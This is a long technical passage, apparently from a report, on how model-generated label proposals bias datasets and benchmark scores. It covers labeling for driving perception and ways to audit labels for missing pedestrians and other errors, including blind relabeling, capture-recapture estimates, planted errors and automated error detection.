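GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as a list. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 0.44 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's score on one label, about trust in community organizations, rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

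Schroeder and colleagues also scored Llama against GPT-4's raw labels, with no human input. Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against human labels. As with the parsers, using one model's output as the reference raised another model's score.

The suggestions also changed the dataset's content. Unaided workers said that four speakers had based their vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's list said that 19 had. Someone using the labels to study vaccine decisions could have reached a different conclusion about what mattered to people.

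Careless work doesn't seem to explain the results. Workers with suggestions spent longer on each excerpt than those without, although they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions. Both groups failed the built-in comprehension checks about equally often. Workers with suggestions also felt more confident, so if a team had asked its reviewers how the work was going, they would probably have said it was going well.

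The task was subjective, however, and unaided workers often disagreed, so a majority of five crowdworkers isn't a perfect standard. With 20 labels to consider, a suggestion may also have reminded people of a label that did apply. Some of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 could therefore reflect better labels. The experiment can't show how much, but an increase of 0.32 is too large to ignore when scoring a model on labels it helped to write.

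### Why agreement between reviewers can be misleading

Labeling teams often measure quality by how much their reviewers agree. But as with the retinal maps, reviewers who correct the same proposals can agree simply because they left the same ones unchanged.

In the conversation study, only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had given were chosen by all five unaided workers. When the tool highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance, that share rose to 38%. A team that used this consensus to measure quality would conclude that highlighting had made the labels much more reliable, even though only what the workers saw first had changed, not the excerpts or the model's labels. Schroeder and colleagues point out that researchers who rely on such agreement need some other reason to believe that the model's judgments are better than people's.

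The problem is worse for omissions, because reviewers who add fewer missing objects can agree more. Suppose a labeling model misses 100 pedestrians and two reviewers search for them independently:

| Share each reviewer adds | Both add | Both leave out | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36 | 16 | 52 |
| 25% | 6 | 56 | 62 |
| 5% | 0 | 90 | 90 |

Two reviewers who each find almost none of the 100 pedestrians agree about 90 of them, while two who each find most of them agree about only 52. If the team compares only the boxes in the two sets of labels, it leaves out the pedestrians whom both reviewers missed.

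In a much older experiment, shared proposals cut disagreement between annotators by about half. As Berzak and colleagues recount, the builders of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of labeled English text, reported in 1993 that annotators agreed on 92.8% of word classes when they worked from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. The builders concluded that the corrected labels were also more accurate, but the parser experiment, in which the human-made labels were reviewed too, found the opposite. The rise in agreement alone couldn't have shown which labels were more accurate.

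In a 2016 study, researchers measured human agreement without influence from a program. They had pairs of students label 300 newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank from scratch, then had a different student correct each version. The two versions agreed on 95.7% of word classes. Programs had been scoring above 97% on the same collection for more than a decade. A program can beat the human agreement rate because it has learned a dataset's conventions unusually well, or because the reference labels began as the output of a similar program, so a score above that rate is a good reason to find out how the test labels were made.

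Agreement can also rise because the labels improve. In *Comprehensive clinical evaluation of deep learning-based auto-segmentation for radiotherapy*, oncologists from several hospitals outlined organs and treatment areas for cervical cancer, with and without a model's help. With help, their average overlap with the original hand-drawn outlines rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and their outlines varied less. This is better evidence than agreement alone because the original outlines were not made by correcting the model's proposals. But if the model had learned from outlines by the hospital that drew the originals, part of the gain could come from copying that hospital's habits.

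In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool*, oncologists accepted or rejected each outline in 96 pairs, one drawn by hand and the other generated by software and then corrected. They accepted both in 81 cases, only the corrected one in eight, and only the hand-drawn one in four. The difference is small enough to be chance, so correcting software outlines rather than drawing them by hand seems to have done little or no harm in this setting.

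### How far the text results apply to images

No published study seems to have repeated the parser experiment with object detectors. Doing so would require labeling the same images three times, once from scratch, once by correcting detector A's output and once by correcting detector B's. The size of the effect in driving data is therefore unknown, and there are reasons to expect it to be either larger or smaller than in text.

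The effect on driving data could be larger because reviewers of driving images also have to find what the model missed, which the parsing task didn't require. But it could also be smaller, since many driving labels are less ambiguous than labels for grammar or the meaning of a conversation.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, provide some support for a smaller effect on classes. They had 11 people choose the class of each of 1,000 objects per dataset without a suggestion, and compared their answers with those of people who saw a proposed class. Seeing the proposal raised the share of people who chose that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and by 6.1 points in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. In KITTI, the driving dataset, the share was 1.8 points lower with a proposal. But the proposals came from other people, not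 a model, and every object in the test already had a box.

A study of cell labeling illustrates how hard it is to find a neutral reference. In *NuCLS*, Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2022) had medical students and graduates classify cell nuclei in breast cancer images, with and without a model's suggestions. The suggestions raised their accuracy from 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The reference labels came from pathologists, who are presumably harder to mislead and who changed their answers less than the students did when shown suggestions. But the pathologists seem to have had the same suggestions on screen when they made the reference labels. If so, some of the students' improvement could come from both groups accepting the same suggestions.

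#### Detectors do best on the kind of labels they learned from

Several vision studies have run tests similar to the parser one, checking whether a model scores higher on test labels that resemble its training labels. In *Benchmarking a Benchmark* (2023), people relabeled COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs. Detectors scored higher when their training and test labels came from the same version (40.3 and 40.9) than when they came from different versions (38.4 and 39.1).

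KITTI shows a much larger effect. Penquitt and colleagues had people relabel its images with an emphasis on finding every object, then scored the same detectors on the old and new labels. The table uses an average precision (AP) that also rewards closely fitting boxes:

| Detector | Trained on KITTI's old labels | Score on old labels | Score on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | Yes | 78.5 | 27.3 |
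| YOLOv8 | Yes | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | No | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Grounding DINO scores more than 35 points below the other three on the old labels but above all of them on the new ones. The researchers think its score probably rose because detections that used to count as false alarms now match a label, as would happen with the 945 hidden pedestrians.

After the researchers retrained the other three detectors on the new labels, the detectors scored 28 to 34 points higher on those labels, which would probably put them back ahead of Grounding DINO. They scored 36 to 44 points lower on the old labels. The researchers note that judging the detectors independently would require a third set of labels or a different task.

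Ordinary labeling mistakes would probably affect scores less than these numbers suggest. KITTI's creators marked some areas as "don't care" and deliberately left the objects there unlabeled, while the new labels include them. Missing labels also can't explain the whole drop. RT-DETR's score on large objects fell from 80 to 44, although the old labels had missed few of them. The two sets of labels may therefore also differ in how people drew boxes or chose classes.

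The KITTI and COCO studies show that detectors learn the habits of whoever labeled their training data, and score higher when the test labels reflect the same habits. People made both versions of each dataset's labels, so the studies don't test model-written labels directly. A model's labeling patterns should have a similar effect, and detectors may learn them more easily because a model applies them more consistently than a group of people would.

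#### When people disagree with the score

*Segment Anything* compared its general-purpose model with ViTDet, a model trained on the dataset used for the test. ViTDet had the higher AP, but people who rated the two models' object outlines preferred Segment Anything's. The paper suggests that ViTDet had learned quirks of the reference labels, such as outlines that never contain holes. Carion and colleagues suspect the same of models trained on another dataset, RefCOCO. Labeling quirks and errors in that dataset accounted for most of SAM 3's low-scoring outlines.

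Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, come closest to testing labels that a model helped to write. They used Segment Anything to redraw the outlines in COCO's test set and added missing objects, mostly from another human-labeled dataset and some from ViTDet models. They inspected every redrawn outline and fixed about 900 poor ones. All fifty detectors they tested had trained on the old outlines, yet all scored higher on the new ones, and their ranking changed.

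The researchers attribute the gains to better labels, and the sharper outlines in their examples support this. But both parsers also gained when a program supplied the starting point, so shared errors could contribute here too. ViTDet had supplied some of the added objects, but detectors with a different design gained more than ViTDet did, which counts against the idea that the labels simply favor the model that helped produce them. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the detectors on a sample of equally careful outlines drawn by hand.

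### When rankings survive

Teams often use a test to choose between models, and for that purpose it may not matter if every score is a few points too high. Absolute scores change easily, and they did so even when Justo Miro and colleagues corrected only the timing of the boxes. But Penquitt and colleagues describe rankings as "largely stable" across their four datasets.

Models keep their ranking when the labels distort every score by about the same amount, which is most likely when the models were trained on the same labels. The three detectors trained on KITTI's old labels kept nearly the same order on the new ones, although two of them ended up tied. The order changed when the comparison included Grounding DINO, which was trained on other data. Supplying the starting labels raised a parser's score by about four points, so a rival would have needed to be about four points better to tie.

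A team comparing two versions of its own detector can therefore trust the ranking more than a team comparing its detector with a supplier's. Even then, if the new version starts to find hidden pedestrians that the labels omit, its measured precision falls, and the team may keep the old version despite the improvement.

A safety claim depends on how often a channel misses people, so a correct ranking also isn't enough to support one. The channel with the blind spot could rank first and still miss 65% of pedestrians behind parked cars, while its test report shows 34%.

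## Auditing labels for errors the labeling model cannot see

To discover that a channel misses 65% of hidden pedestrians rather than 34%, a team needs information that its labeling model didn't supply. The table lists several kinds of audit that can provide some of it, ordered roughly from least to most dependent on the labels they check.

| Audit | How it works | What it can find | What it misses |
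|---|---|---|---|
| Blind relabeling | People label a sample from scratch | All four kinds of error | Whatever people also overlook |
| Two-pass estimate | A formula compares two sets of labels | The number of objects missing from both | Objects that neither pass could have found |
| Physical checks | Software compares boxes with motion and sensor timing | Misplaced boxes | Objects without a box |
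| Planted errors | The team removes correct boxes and counts how many reviewers restore | How well reviewers search | How well they search for harder objects |
| Automated error detection | Software compares the labels with another model's detections | Errors the other model doesn't share | Shared blind spots |

### Blind relabeling

In blind relabeling, people label a sample of recordings from scratch without seeing any model's boxes. An auditor then examines every difference between the new labels and the reference labels. If an object appears only in the new labels and the auditor confirms that it is real, the reference labels omitted it.

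Annotators seem to find more missing objects when the existing boxes are hidden. When Penquitt and colleagues relabeled the Cityscapes street scenes, annotators labeled the 500 validation images from scratch. On the 2,975 training images, they saw the original boxes and only had to add missing objects. They found omissions equal to 12.2% of the original labels in the validation images and 7.6% in the training images. The two sets contain different images, so the visible boxes may not explain the whole gap.

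The team has to sample recordings, because a sample of labeled objects can't include an object the model failed to label. It should also spread the sample over many drives.

Searching is fairly quick. On KITTI, Penquitt and colleagues' annotators took an average of 3.5 seconds to look through one image for one class and mark each object with a point. With seven classes and three annotators per class, that comes to about 73 seconds per image, or 20 hours for 1,000 images. Drawing the boxes and choosing the classes takes more time, and annotators took about twice as long to choose a class when they had no suggested answer.

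#### How many objects to relabel

Suppose the relabelers find *n* objects and the reference labels contain all of them. If the true omission rate were *p*, this would happen with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the omission rate, which is close to 3/*n*:

| Objects checked, none omitted | 95% upper bound on the omission rate |
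|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* if the audit finds one omission and about 6.3/*n* if it finds two. To support a limit of 1%, a team therefore needs to audit 300 objects if it finds no omissions, about 475 if it finds one, or 630 if it finds two.

The formula assumes that the objects are independent, which objects from the same drive usually aren't. If each drive contributes ten pedestrians and omissions within a drive have a correlation of 0.2, 300 pedestrians carry about as much information as 107 independent ones, which raises the bound from 1% to 2.8%.

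#### Why to split the sample by object type and condition

In the running example, a random audit of 1,000 pedestrians would include only about 20 partly hidden by parked cars. The reviewed labels omit 52.5% of hidden pedestrians and 0.8% of the others, so the audit would find about ten omissions among the 20 and about eight among the other 980. If the team reports only the total, it will conclude that its labels omit 1.8% of pedestrians.

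If the team splits the same results by condition, it will see that about half of the hidden pedestrians are missing from the labels. With ten of 20 missing, the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 70%, which is imprecise but enough to reveal a serious problem.

Twenty hidden pedestrians are too few to show that the team has fixed the problem, though. Even if the next audit finds no omissions among that many, the labels could still omit up to 14% of all hidden pedestrians. To show that the labels omit no more than 1%, the audit would have to find no omissions among 300 hidden pedestrians, and a random sample would need about 15,000 pedestrians to include that many. Random sampling is impractical for rarer groups. If one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none.

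The team therefore has to look for such cases deliberately. It shouldn't use the labeling model's detections to find them, because it would mostly get the hidden pedestrians the model had detected. It can instead use maps of parking lanes, weather records and staged recordings, which don't depend on those detections. To estimate the overall omission rate, the team weights each group by its real share of pedestrians.

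#### What relabeling four datasets found

Penquitt and colleagues' 2026 study is the largest recent example of relabeling, with 5,000 hours of paid annotation. The number of labeled objects rose by 60% in KITTI, from 39,597 to 63,348, and by 40% in the part of COCO they relabeled, from 36,781 to 51,487. It rose by 8.6% in Pascal VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, and by 5.1% in Cityscapes.

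Omissions were the most common error in all four datasets. In KITTI, the researchers counted 22,710 omitted objects, 7,167 misplaced boxes and 1,026 wrong classes. But most of the omitted objects were small or lay in the unlabeled "don't care" areas:

| KITTI objects included in the count | Omitted from the original labels |
|---|---|
| All | 22,710 |
| Outside "don't care" areas | 6,650 |
| Outside those areas and at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 |
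| Outside those areas and at least 40 pixels tall | 545 |

COCO shows a similar pattern. Its omissions fall from 16,219 to 3,182 if the count includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall, and many of the rest come from crowds that the original labelers enclosed in a single box.

Before starting an audit, a team should therefore decide which objects its labels must contain. In KITTI images with 896 labeled pedestrians, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found between 42 and 683 more that the labels omitted, depending on the minimum size, the treatment of "don't care" areas and how sure the annotators had to be. A driving team can't simply choose the strictest rule to get the lowest count, because a pedestrian who looks small now may be directly in front of the car a few seconds later.

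Some kinds of people were missing from KITTI's original labels far more often than others. Those labels contained 222 sitting people, and the new ones contain 1,030. Waymo's offline system also had trouble with sitting pedestrians.

#### What the relabelers missed

Even this relabeling was incomplete. Experts searched 600 images from each dataset, or 500 for Cityscapes, and calculated the share of visible objects missing from each set of labels. The last column combines the new labels with the valid original labels that the relabelers had missed:

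| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

Only one expert checked each image, so the true shares could be higher.

The 3/*n* bound covers only objects that the relabelers can find, so it can be too low when they miss some. Suppose they find 300 hidden pedestrians, all of whom have labels, but overlook another 30 whom the labels also omit. The bound is 1%, but the true omission rate is 30 out of 330, or 9%.

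Asking people to search in more than one way can help find objects that a single method misses. In the study of KITTI's pedestrians, annotators who drew boxes directly produced 2,833 boxes around people. Others, who first marked each person with a point, produced 2,099. The two methods combined produced 3,078.

### Two-pass estimates

Even careful relabelers miss objects, so a team may want to estimate how many are missing from both sets of labels. Epidemiologists use a method called capture-recapture for a similar problem, counting deaths or infections from incomplete registers.

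Suppose one pass finds *n*₁ objects, another finds *n*₂, and *m* objects appear in both. The first pass found *m* of the *n*₂ objects in the second, so its recall on those objects is *m*/*n*₂. If it found the same share of all *N* objects, then *n*₁/*N* = *m*/*n*₂, which gives

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If one pass finds 90 objects, the other finds 80, and 72 appear in both, the estimated total is 100. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses the same method to estimate the number of deaths missing from both of its sources as *bc*/*a*, where *a* deaths appear in both sources, *b* only in the first and *c* only in the second.

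#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula fails when some objects are harder to find than others. Each row of this table describes 1,000 real objects and two passes that search independently:

| Objects | Each pass finds | Both find | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 found 95% of the time | 950 | 903 | 1,000 |
| 800 found 95% of the time, 200 found 30% of the time | 820 | 740 | 909 |
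| 800 found 95% of the time, 200 never found | 760 | 722 | 800 |

In the last row, the estimated total is 760 × 760 / 722 = 800 objects. The two passes together found 798, so the team would conclude that the passes had missed two objects when they had actually missed 202.

Separate estimates for each group can fix the problem in the middle row. Each pass finds 60 of the 200 hard objects and both find the same 18, so the estimate for that group is 60 × 60 / 18, or 200, the correct number. The Bohol study also made separate estimates by sex, age and municipality. But separate estimates don't help with the last row, where neither pass found any hard objects.

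*A three-source capture-recapture estimate of the number of new HIV diagnoses* lists four assumptions behind the method. The population must not change between passes, which is easy to satisfy with a recording. The team must correctly match the objects that appear in both passes. If its software fails to match two boxes around the same car, *m* will be too low and the estimate too high. The other two are that all objects are equally easy to find and that the passes are independent. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, neither can be tested directly.

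Both are doubtful for driving labels. If an object found in one pass is more likely to be found in the other, the estimate will be too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* identifies this as a possible problem in French hospital data, because the doctors who code a diagnosis are often also the ones who report the case to other registers. Two sets of labels are similarly connected if reviewers made both by correcting the same model's proposals.

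The Bohol researchers found that two official sources were highly interdependent, so they merged them and compared the result with church records. A labeling team could likewise treat all labels derived from one model as a single source and compare them with labels from a blind pass.

The French review recommends at least three sources. With three, a statistical model can allow for dependence between pairs of sources, but it still has to assume no further dependence among all three. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* tested five estimators in eight simulated scenarios, and none was unbiased in all of them. In the most complex scenario, the estimators that allowed detection in one source to depend on detection in another came within 20–30% of the true total.

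#### A check on real labels

Penquitt and colleagues' counts allow a rough test of the formula. About 38,700 objects appear in both KITTI's original labels and the new ones, and about 24,600 appear only in the new ones. Another 448 appear only in the original labels and passed a later review. The formula gives 448 × 24,600 / 38,700, or about 285 objects missing from both sets, about 0.5% of the total. But the experts found that the combined labels lacked 10.6% of visible objects. For COCO, the formula gives about 2%, while the experts found 3.6%.

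Part of this difference may come from objects that the experts counted but the new labels left out because annotators couldn't agree on a class. Even so, the KITTI estimate is about 20 times too low, probably because small and hidden objects were hard to find in both passes. If the matching is reliable, a team should treat a two-pass estimate as a minimum.

### Physical checks

People can also make the same mistake as the labeling model, in which case blind relabeling won't reveal it. Some of these mistakes conflict with how objects move, and Justo Miro and colleagues used such conflicts to find misplaced boxes.

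The errors arise because a rotating lidar takes about 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, but the dataset gives all the boxes in that scan a single reference time. A car traveling at 30 meters per second moves 3 meters during one scan. If the lidar reaches the car 30 milliseconds after the reference time, its points are 0.9 meters ahead of where the car was at that time. A labeler who fits the box to the points will place the box 0.9 meters too far forward. A second labeler using the same method will make the same error, and so will a model trained on their boxes.

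The researchers' software corrects each track as follows:

1. It starts from the original boxes and estimates the object's position, heading, speed, acceleration and rate of turn.
2. It uses this motion to move each lidar point to where it would have been at the reference time.
3. It searches for boxes that contain as many of the moved points as possible and have sides close to them, while keeping the whole path physically plausible.

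The researchers ran it on ten recordings from each of three datasets: Argoverse 2, MAN TruckScenes and a private one. The original boxes were up to 2.5 meters from the corrected ones. Most of the error lay along the direction of travel, and it grew with the object's speed but not with its distance from the recording vehicle. In Argoverse 2, where the lidar points come after the reference time, the boxes tended to be too far forward. In the other two datasets, where the lidar scanned most of the traffic before that time, they tended to be too far back. This is strong evidence that timing, not careless drawing, caused the errors.

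The corrected boxes contained 18% to 30% more of the moved points than the original boxes. This is weaker evidence that the corrections are accurate, because the software was designed to fit as many of those points as possible inside the boxes. The ten Argoverse 2 recordings also had the fastest traffic in the dataset, so the errors in the rest are probably smaller.

To find out how much such errors could affect a benchmark, the researchers treated Argoverse 2's validation labels as correct and moved the boxes by random amounts similar to the errors they had measured. The average precision of one detector, VoxelNeXt, fell from 30.5 to 26.0. The 4.5-point drop is about twice VoxelNeXt's 2.3-point lead over the previous best detector. The real effect could be smaller, because real timing errors are systematic and detectors can learn to reproduce them.

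The method can't find omissions because it needs at least two existing boxes for each object. A simpler physical check can find some of them. If a pedestrian's track stops in the middle of the road and a new one starts nearby a second later, the labels probably omit her in the frames between the two tracks. The check can't find a pedestrian who has no box in any frame, because she has no track.

### Planted errors

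A team can test its reviewers by planting errors. It removes boxes that it knows to be correct from the proposals and counts how many the reviewers restore. In video, it should remove an object's box from every frame, because a box that disappears for only one frame is easy to notice. If the reviewers restore 120 of 200 boxes, the estimated rate at which they add missing boxes is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 53% to 67%. The team can also plant wrong classes, misplaced boxes and invented objects. After the test, it puts back any box that the reviewers didn't restore.

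Planting omissions is one of the few ways to measure an addition rate directly, but planted omissions may be easier to find than real ones. The team can remove a box only if a model or a person has already found the object, so very hard objects are rarely included.

In the running example, the labeling model's correct boxes cover 96,640 pedestrians, only 600 of whom are partly hidden. If the team removes 1,000 of these boxes at random, about six will belong to hidden pedestrians. Among the pedestrians the model missed, 42% are hidden. Suppose reviewers add boxes for 25% of hidden pedestrians and 60% of the others, whether the team removed the box or the model missed the pedestrian. The test will then give an addition rate of about 60%, although reviewers add only 45% of all the pedestrians the model missed and 25% of the hidden ones. Among pedestrians who aren't hidden, those whose boxes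 the team removed are probably easier to see than those the model missed, which would make the gap even larger.

No experiment seems to have compared how often people find planted and real omissions in driving data, but there is a comparison for software. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, trained a model to find label errors by planting them in several datasets. Their program went through the labeled objects and planted an error with a probability of 20% each time. It either deleted the object's label, changed its class, or added an invented object elsewhere in the image. The researchers then tested the model on planted and real errors in Cityscapes:

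| Errors in the test | Number | Share found | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 3,106 | 96% | 40% |
| Real | 459 | 70% | 7% |

The share of correct flags would have fallen anyway because real errors were rarer. The drop from 96% to 70% is harder to explain away, and the true difference is probably larger, because the list of real errors came from checking what this model and one older method had flagged. It leaves out any error that both missed.

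A better test uses objects that the labeling model actually missed. Blind relabeling gives the team a list of these objects, confirmed by an auditor. The team can give reviewers the recordings containing them, with the model's original proposals, and count how many of the listed objects the reviewers add. This measures the addition rate on objects that were hard for the model, and the team can calculate it separately for hidden pedestrians. The test still leaves out objects that the relabelers missed.

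### Automated error detection

Blind relabeling covers only a sample, so teams also use software to search the whole dataset. The software usually runs a detector on the labeled images and flags confident detections that match no label. A person then checks the flagged detections, starting with the most likely label errors.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* tested label error detection tools on KITTI's pedestrians. In its system, REC✓D (read "rechecked"), several people review each flag by answering short questions, such as whether the object in the box is a real human. In the main test, the original labels had omitted or badly misplaced 330 pedestrians. Tools based on one detector could find at most 186 of them, missing 44%, and tools based on another could find at most 260. When the test included smaller pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. The study attributes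 these misses mainly to the detectors, which limit what the tools can flag.

The study also found that careless checking can make labels worse. When people answered only the question "Is the object a pedestrian?", they introduced several hundred new errors, more than they fixed.

Penquitt and colleagues (2026) tested similar tools on all four relabeled datasets. One method ranked the unmatched detections by confidence. At the best balance between missed errors and false flags, it found 62% of KITTI's label errors, and 57% of its flags were right. On Cityscapes, it found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its flags were right. It beat three more elaborate methods on all four datasets.

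A very low threshold finds nearly every error, but the flags take a long time to check. Checking every unmatched detection in KITTI would have found more than 99% of the errors, partly because even a slight overlap counted as a match. But there were roughly 230 flags per image, and fewer than 2% of them were right. At two seconds per flag, one person would need about 960 hours to check them all. By the annotators' average times, three people could search every image for every class in about 150 hours in total, not counting the time to draw boxes.

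#### Using a vision-language model to check the flags

*AutoVDC* (Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2025) replaces the human checker with a vision-language model. The system, developed at Mercedes-Benz, compares a detector's boxes with the labels and uses the model to check each disagreement. On KITTI images with 758 planted errors, the best version found 92% of the errors, and 94% of its flags were correct. On the same images without planted errors, it flagged 71 labels, and people confirmed that 39 were wrong.

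When the researchers used the system to clean the labels, it removed 696 planted errors and 46 valid labels. They suggest the valid labels could be rare, difficult cases. Automatic cleaning could therefore delete some of the labels a team most needs.

Vasa and colleagues state that their system doesn't address systematic errors. If the detector repeats such an error, its output matches the labels, so the vision-language model never receives the case.

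#### Why a related detector is a poor auditor

A detector trained on labels with random errors can still help find those errors. Vasa and colleagues planted random errors in 15% of the labels in nuImages, another driving dataset, and trained a detector on them. Their system found 77% of the errors planted in the test images.

Unlike random mistakes, systematic omissions don't average out in training. In the running example, the reviewed labels omit 1,050 hidden pedestrians. The channel trained on labels from the same pipeline detects only 73 of them, so as an auditor it could flag at most 7% of the omissions. The better channel detects 945 and could flag 90%. An audit with the first channel would also produce far fewer flags, which a team could easily mistake for a sign of good labels. As with redundant channels, a different architecture wouldn't solve this.

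The 2026 benchmark results are consistent with this. Three of the methods used Grounding DINO, which hadn't trained on KITTI's labels, and a fourth used Cascade R-CNN. Cascade R-CNN scored about twice as high as Grounding DINO on KITTI's original labels (54 versus 25), but the method that used it was the worst at ranking label errors. The methods also differed in other ways, so the detector may not be the reason. But a high score on the existing labels is not enough to make a detector good at auditing them.

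Before relying on a detector for an audit, a team can run it on the recordings the team has relabeled blind and count how many confirmed omissions it flags for each type of object and condition. If the detector flags 80% of ordinary omitted pedestrians but only 5% of hidden ones, a short list of flags is weak evidence that the labels for the rest of the dataset omit few hidden pedestrians.

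## Keeping labels independent and the evidence to ask for

An audit measures the omissions a labeling model has already left in the labels. A team can also limit that model's influence beforehand by deciding which recordings get proposals, when reviewers see them, and which models generate them. These decisions add labeling time, and some make individual labels worse.

### Label test data from scratch

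The most useful rule is to pre-label only the training data and have people label the test data from scratch. Objects the labeling model misses can still weaken a channel, but the test can reveal this because the labelers searched each scene without seeing the model's boxes.

Labels that people make independently can reveal objects the model consistently misses, because people don't necessarily miss the same ones. The main objection is that people do miss objects, as the relabeling of KITTI showed. Having two people label each recording separately would catch more, at about twice the cost.

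The other objection is that labeling from scratch is slow, but proposals may save less time than a team expects. In *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023), Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues recommend showing a proposed class only if the bias is acceptable and the proposals make labeling about three times faster. In their comparison of five image collections, proposals made people 4.4 times faster on plankton but only 1.2 to 2.5 times faster on the other four. Plankton was also the collection where people were most inclined to accept an implausible proposal. These speed-ups are for choosing a class, and the gain for drawing boxes could be larger.

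If proposals speed up labeling enough, a team can use the saved time to collect more answers per image. At three times the speed, five answers with proposals take less time than three without. In a test on images of vertebrae, a network trained on five assisted answers per image, corrected for bias, came slightly closer to the reference labels than one trained on three unassisted answers. When both networks had five answers per image, the one trained on unassisted answers did slightly better. This supports using proposals for training data if several people label each item, but few driving teams can afford that many labelers.

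### Show proposals after an unaided pass

A reviewer can also label a frame and save the result before seeing the model's boxes. She can then add objects that only the model found, and the team can see what she and the model each missed.

This costs even more than labeling from scratch, so it suits test sets and samples. The review can also introduce errors, as when some of the pathologists in the tumor-cell experiment replaced a right answer with a wrong one after seeing the model's estimate. A sensible precaution is to let reviewers add objects after seeing the proposals but have a second person approve any deletion.

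The objects added in the review also favor the model that proposed them, so a team that tests a related channel should calculate the channel's score on the unaided labels as well.

### Search for missing objects as a separate task

For training data, the best use of extra labeling time is probably a separate search for objects the model missed. In the retraining example, recall on hidden pedestrians rose only if reviewers added more than about 15% of those the model had missed. The labeling tool can hide the model's boxes during the search while the annotator marks every object she sees, and flag each mark that has no matching box.

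The time needed depends on how many frames people search. At the pace of the KITTI relabeling, one person takes about 25 seconds to search an image for seven classes, and a million images would take about 6,800 hours. But recordings often contain ten frames per second, and an object found in one frame is easy to follow into the next. Searching one frame per second would cut the time to about 680 hours, although people could miss a pedestrian who is visible for less than a second. Either way, they will overlook some of the pedestrians the model missed.

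### Use unrelated labeling models for different channels

If one model labels the camera channel's training data and an unrelated model labels the lidar channel's, the two channels are less likely to learn the same omissions. But a second labeling model trained on the first one's labels adds little independence, even if its architecture is different.

In the running example, the channel trained on the reviewed labels found only 73 of the hidden pedestrians that those labels omit. A second labeling model trained on the same labels would find about as many, so adding its boxes would raise coverage only from 950 to 1,023 of the 2,000 hidden pedestrians. An unrelated model might also find 35% of hidden pedestrians, but it would have no particular tendency to miss the ones the labels omit, so it would add about 370 and raise coverage to about 1,320.

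An unrelated model needs its own human labels, preferably from different labelers. Labeling 100,000 boxes at 26 seconds each would take about 720 hours. The team also has to maintain two pipelines and deal with labels that differ in box size and class.

The benefit is uncertain too. In tests by Gottschalk and colleagues, training the networks on separate images made each one less accurate and did not make joint failures rarer. A team shouldn't give one channel clearly worse labels just to make the labels differ. In the joint-miss example, completing the labels for one channel cut joint misses by about a third.

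### Keep a channel's ancestors out of its test labels

A channel's ancestors are the models whose output it learned from, directly or through another model. If an ancestor proposed the test labels, the channel's score is probably too high. To prevent this, the team has to record which labels each model learned from, use those records to trace every channel's ancestors, and check whether any of them helped label the test set.

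Models can also be related because they started from the same weights. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, describes a road-sign detector whose developers start from the weights of a network in an autonomous truck. If the labeling model for the test set started from those weights too, it could have the same weaknesses as the detector, even if the two shared no labels.

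This rule often excludes the team's best labeling model. After a few rounds of retraining, nearly every model the team owns may be an ancestor, and a supplier may not disclose which foundation model it used. Excluding ancestors is also not enough. In the parser experiment, starting from another parser's output removed only about 60% of the gain in score. Proposals from an unrelated model are probably good enough for routine development tests, but a test that supports a safety claim should use labels made from scratch.

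### Keep a random share free of proposals

A team can permanently reserve a small share of its recordings for labeling without model proposals. Software should choose whole drives at random as they arrive, before any model has processed them. The team can use the reserved drives as a control group, comparing them with the rest of the data and repeating the comparison whenever it changes the labeling model.

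Suppose a team's drives contain a million pedestrians, and the team reserves 2% of the drives for people to label from scratch. They label about 20,000 pedestrians, which takes roughly 145 hours. About 400 of these pedestrians are partly hidden by parked cars, which is enough to show if the model misses many like them. The team still needs to search deliberately for rarer groups, such as wheelchair users.

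A share this small can measure a bias but does little to limit it. Under Taori and Hashimoto's formula, with 2% human labels, the bias can grow to 50 times the difference that a single round of training can introduce. The reserved drives also lose their value if the team keeps adjusting its models to do well on them, so part of the share should stay unused until the final test.

### The case for heavy auto-labeling

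The best argument for auto-labeling is that a detector can't learn from events missing from its training data. If an event happens once in 100 hours of driving, the 6.4 hours in Waymo's hand-labeled dataset have about a 6% chance of including it. The 1,500 hours in nuPlan would include it about 15 times. Incomplete labels can also be much better than none, as they were for the K-Radar network in sleet.

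A model can also apply a labeling rule more consistently than a large group of people. Hawkins points out that labeling errors become more likely as the labeling team grows and its members' practices diverge. Detailed instructions don't necessarily help. A practitioner interviewed for *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), a study of labeling requirements for automated driving, said that "more complexity increases inaccuracies, even with perfect data."

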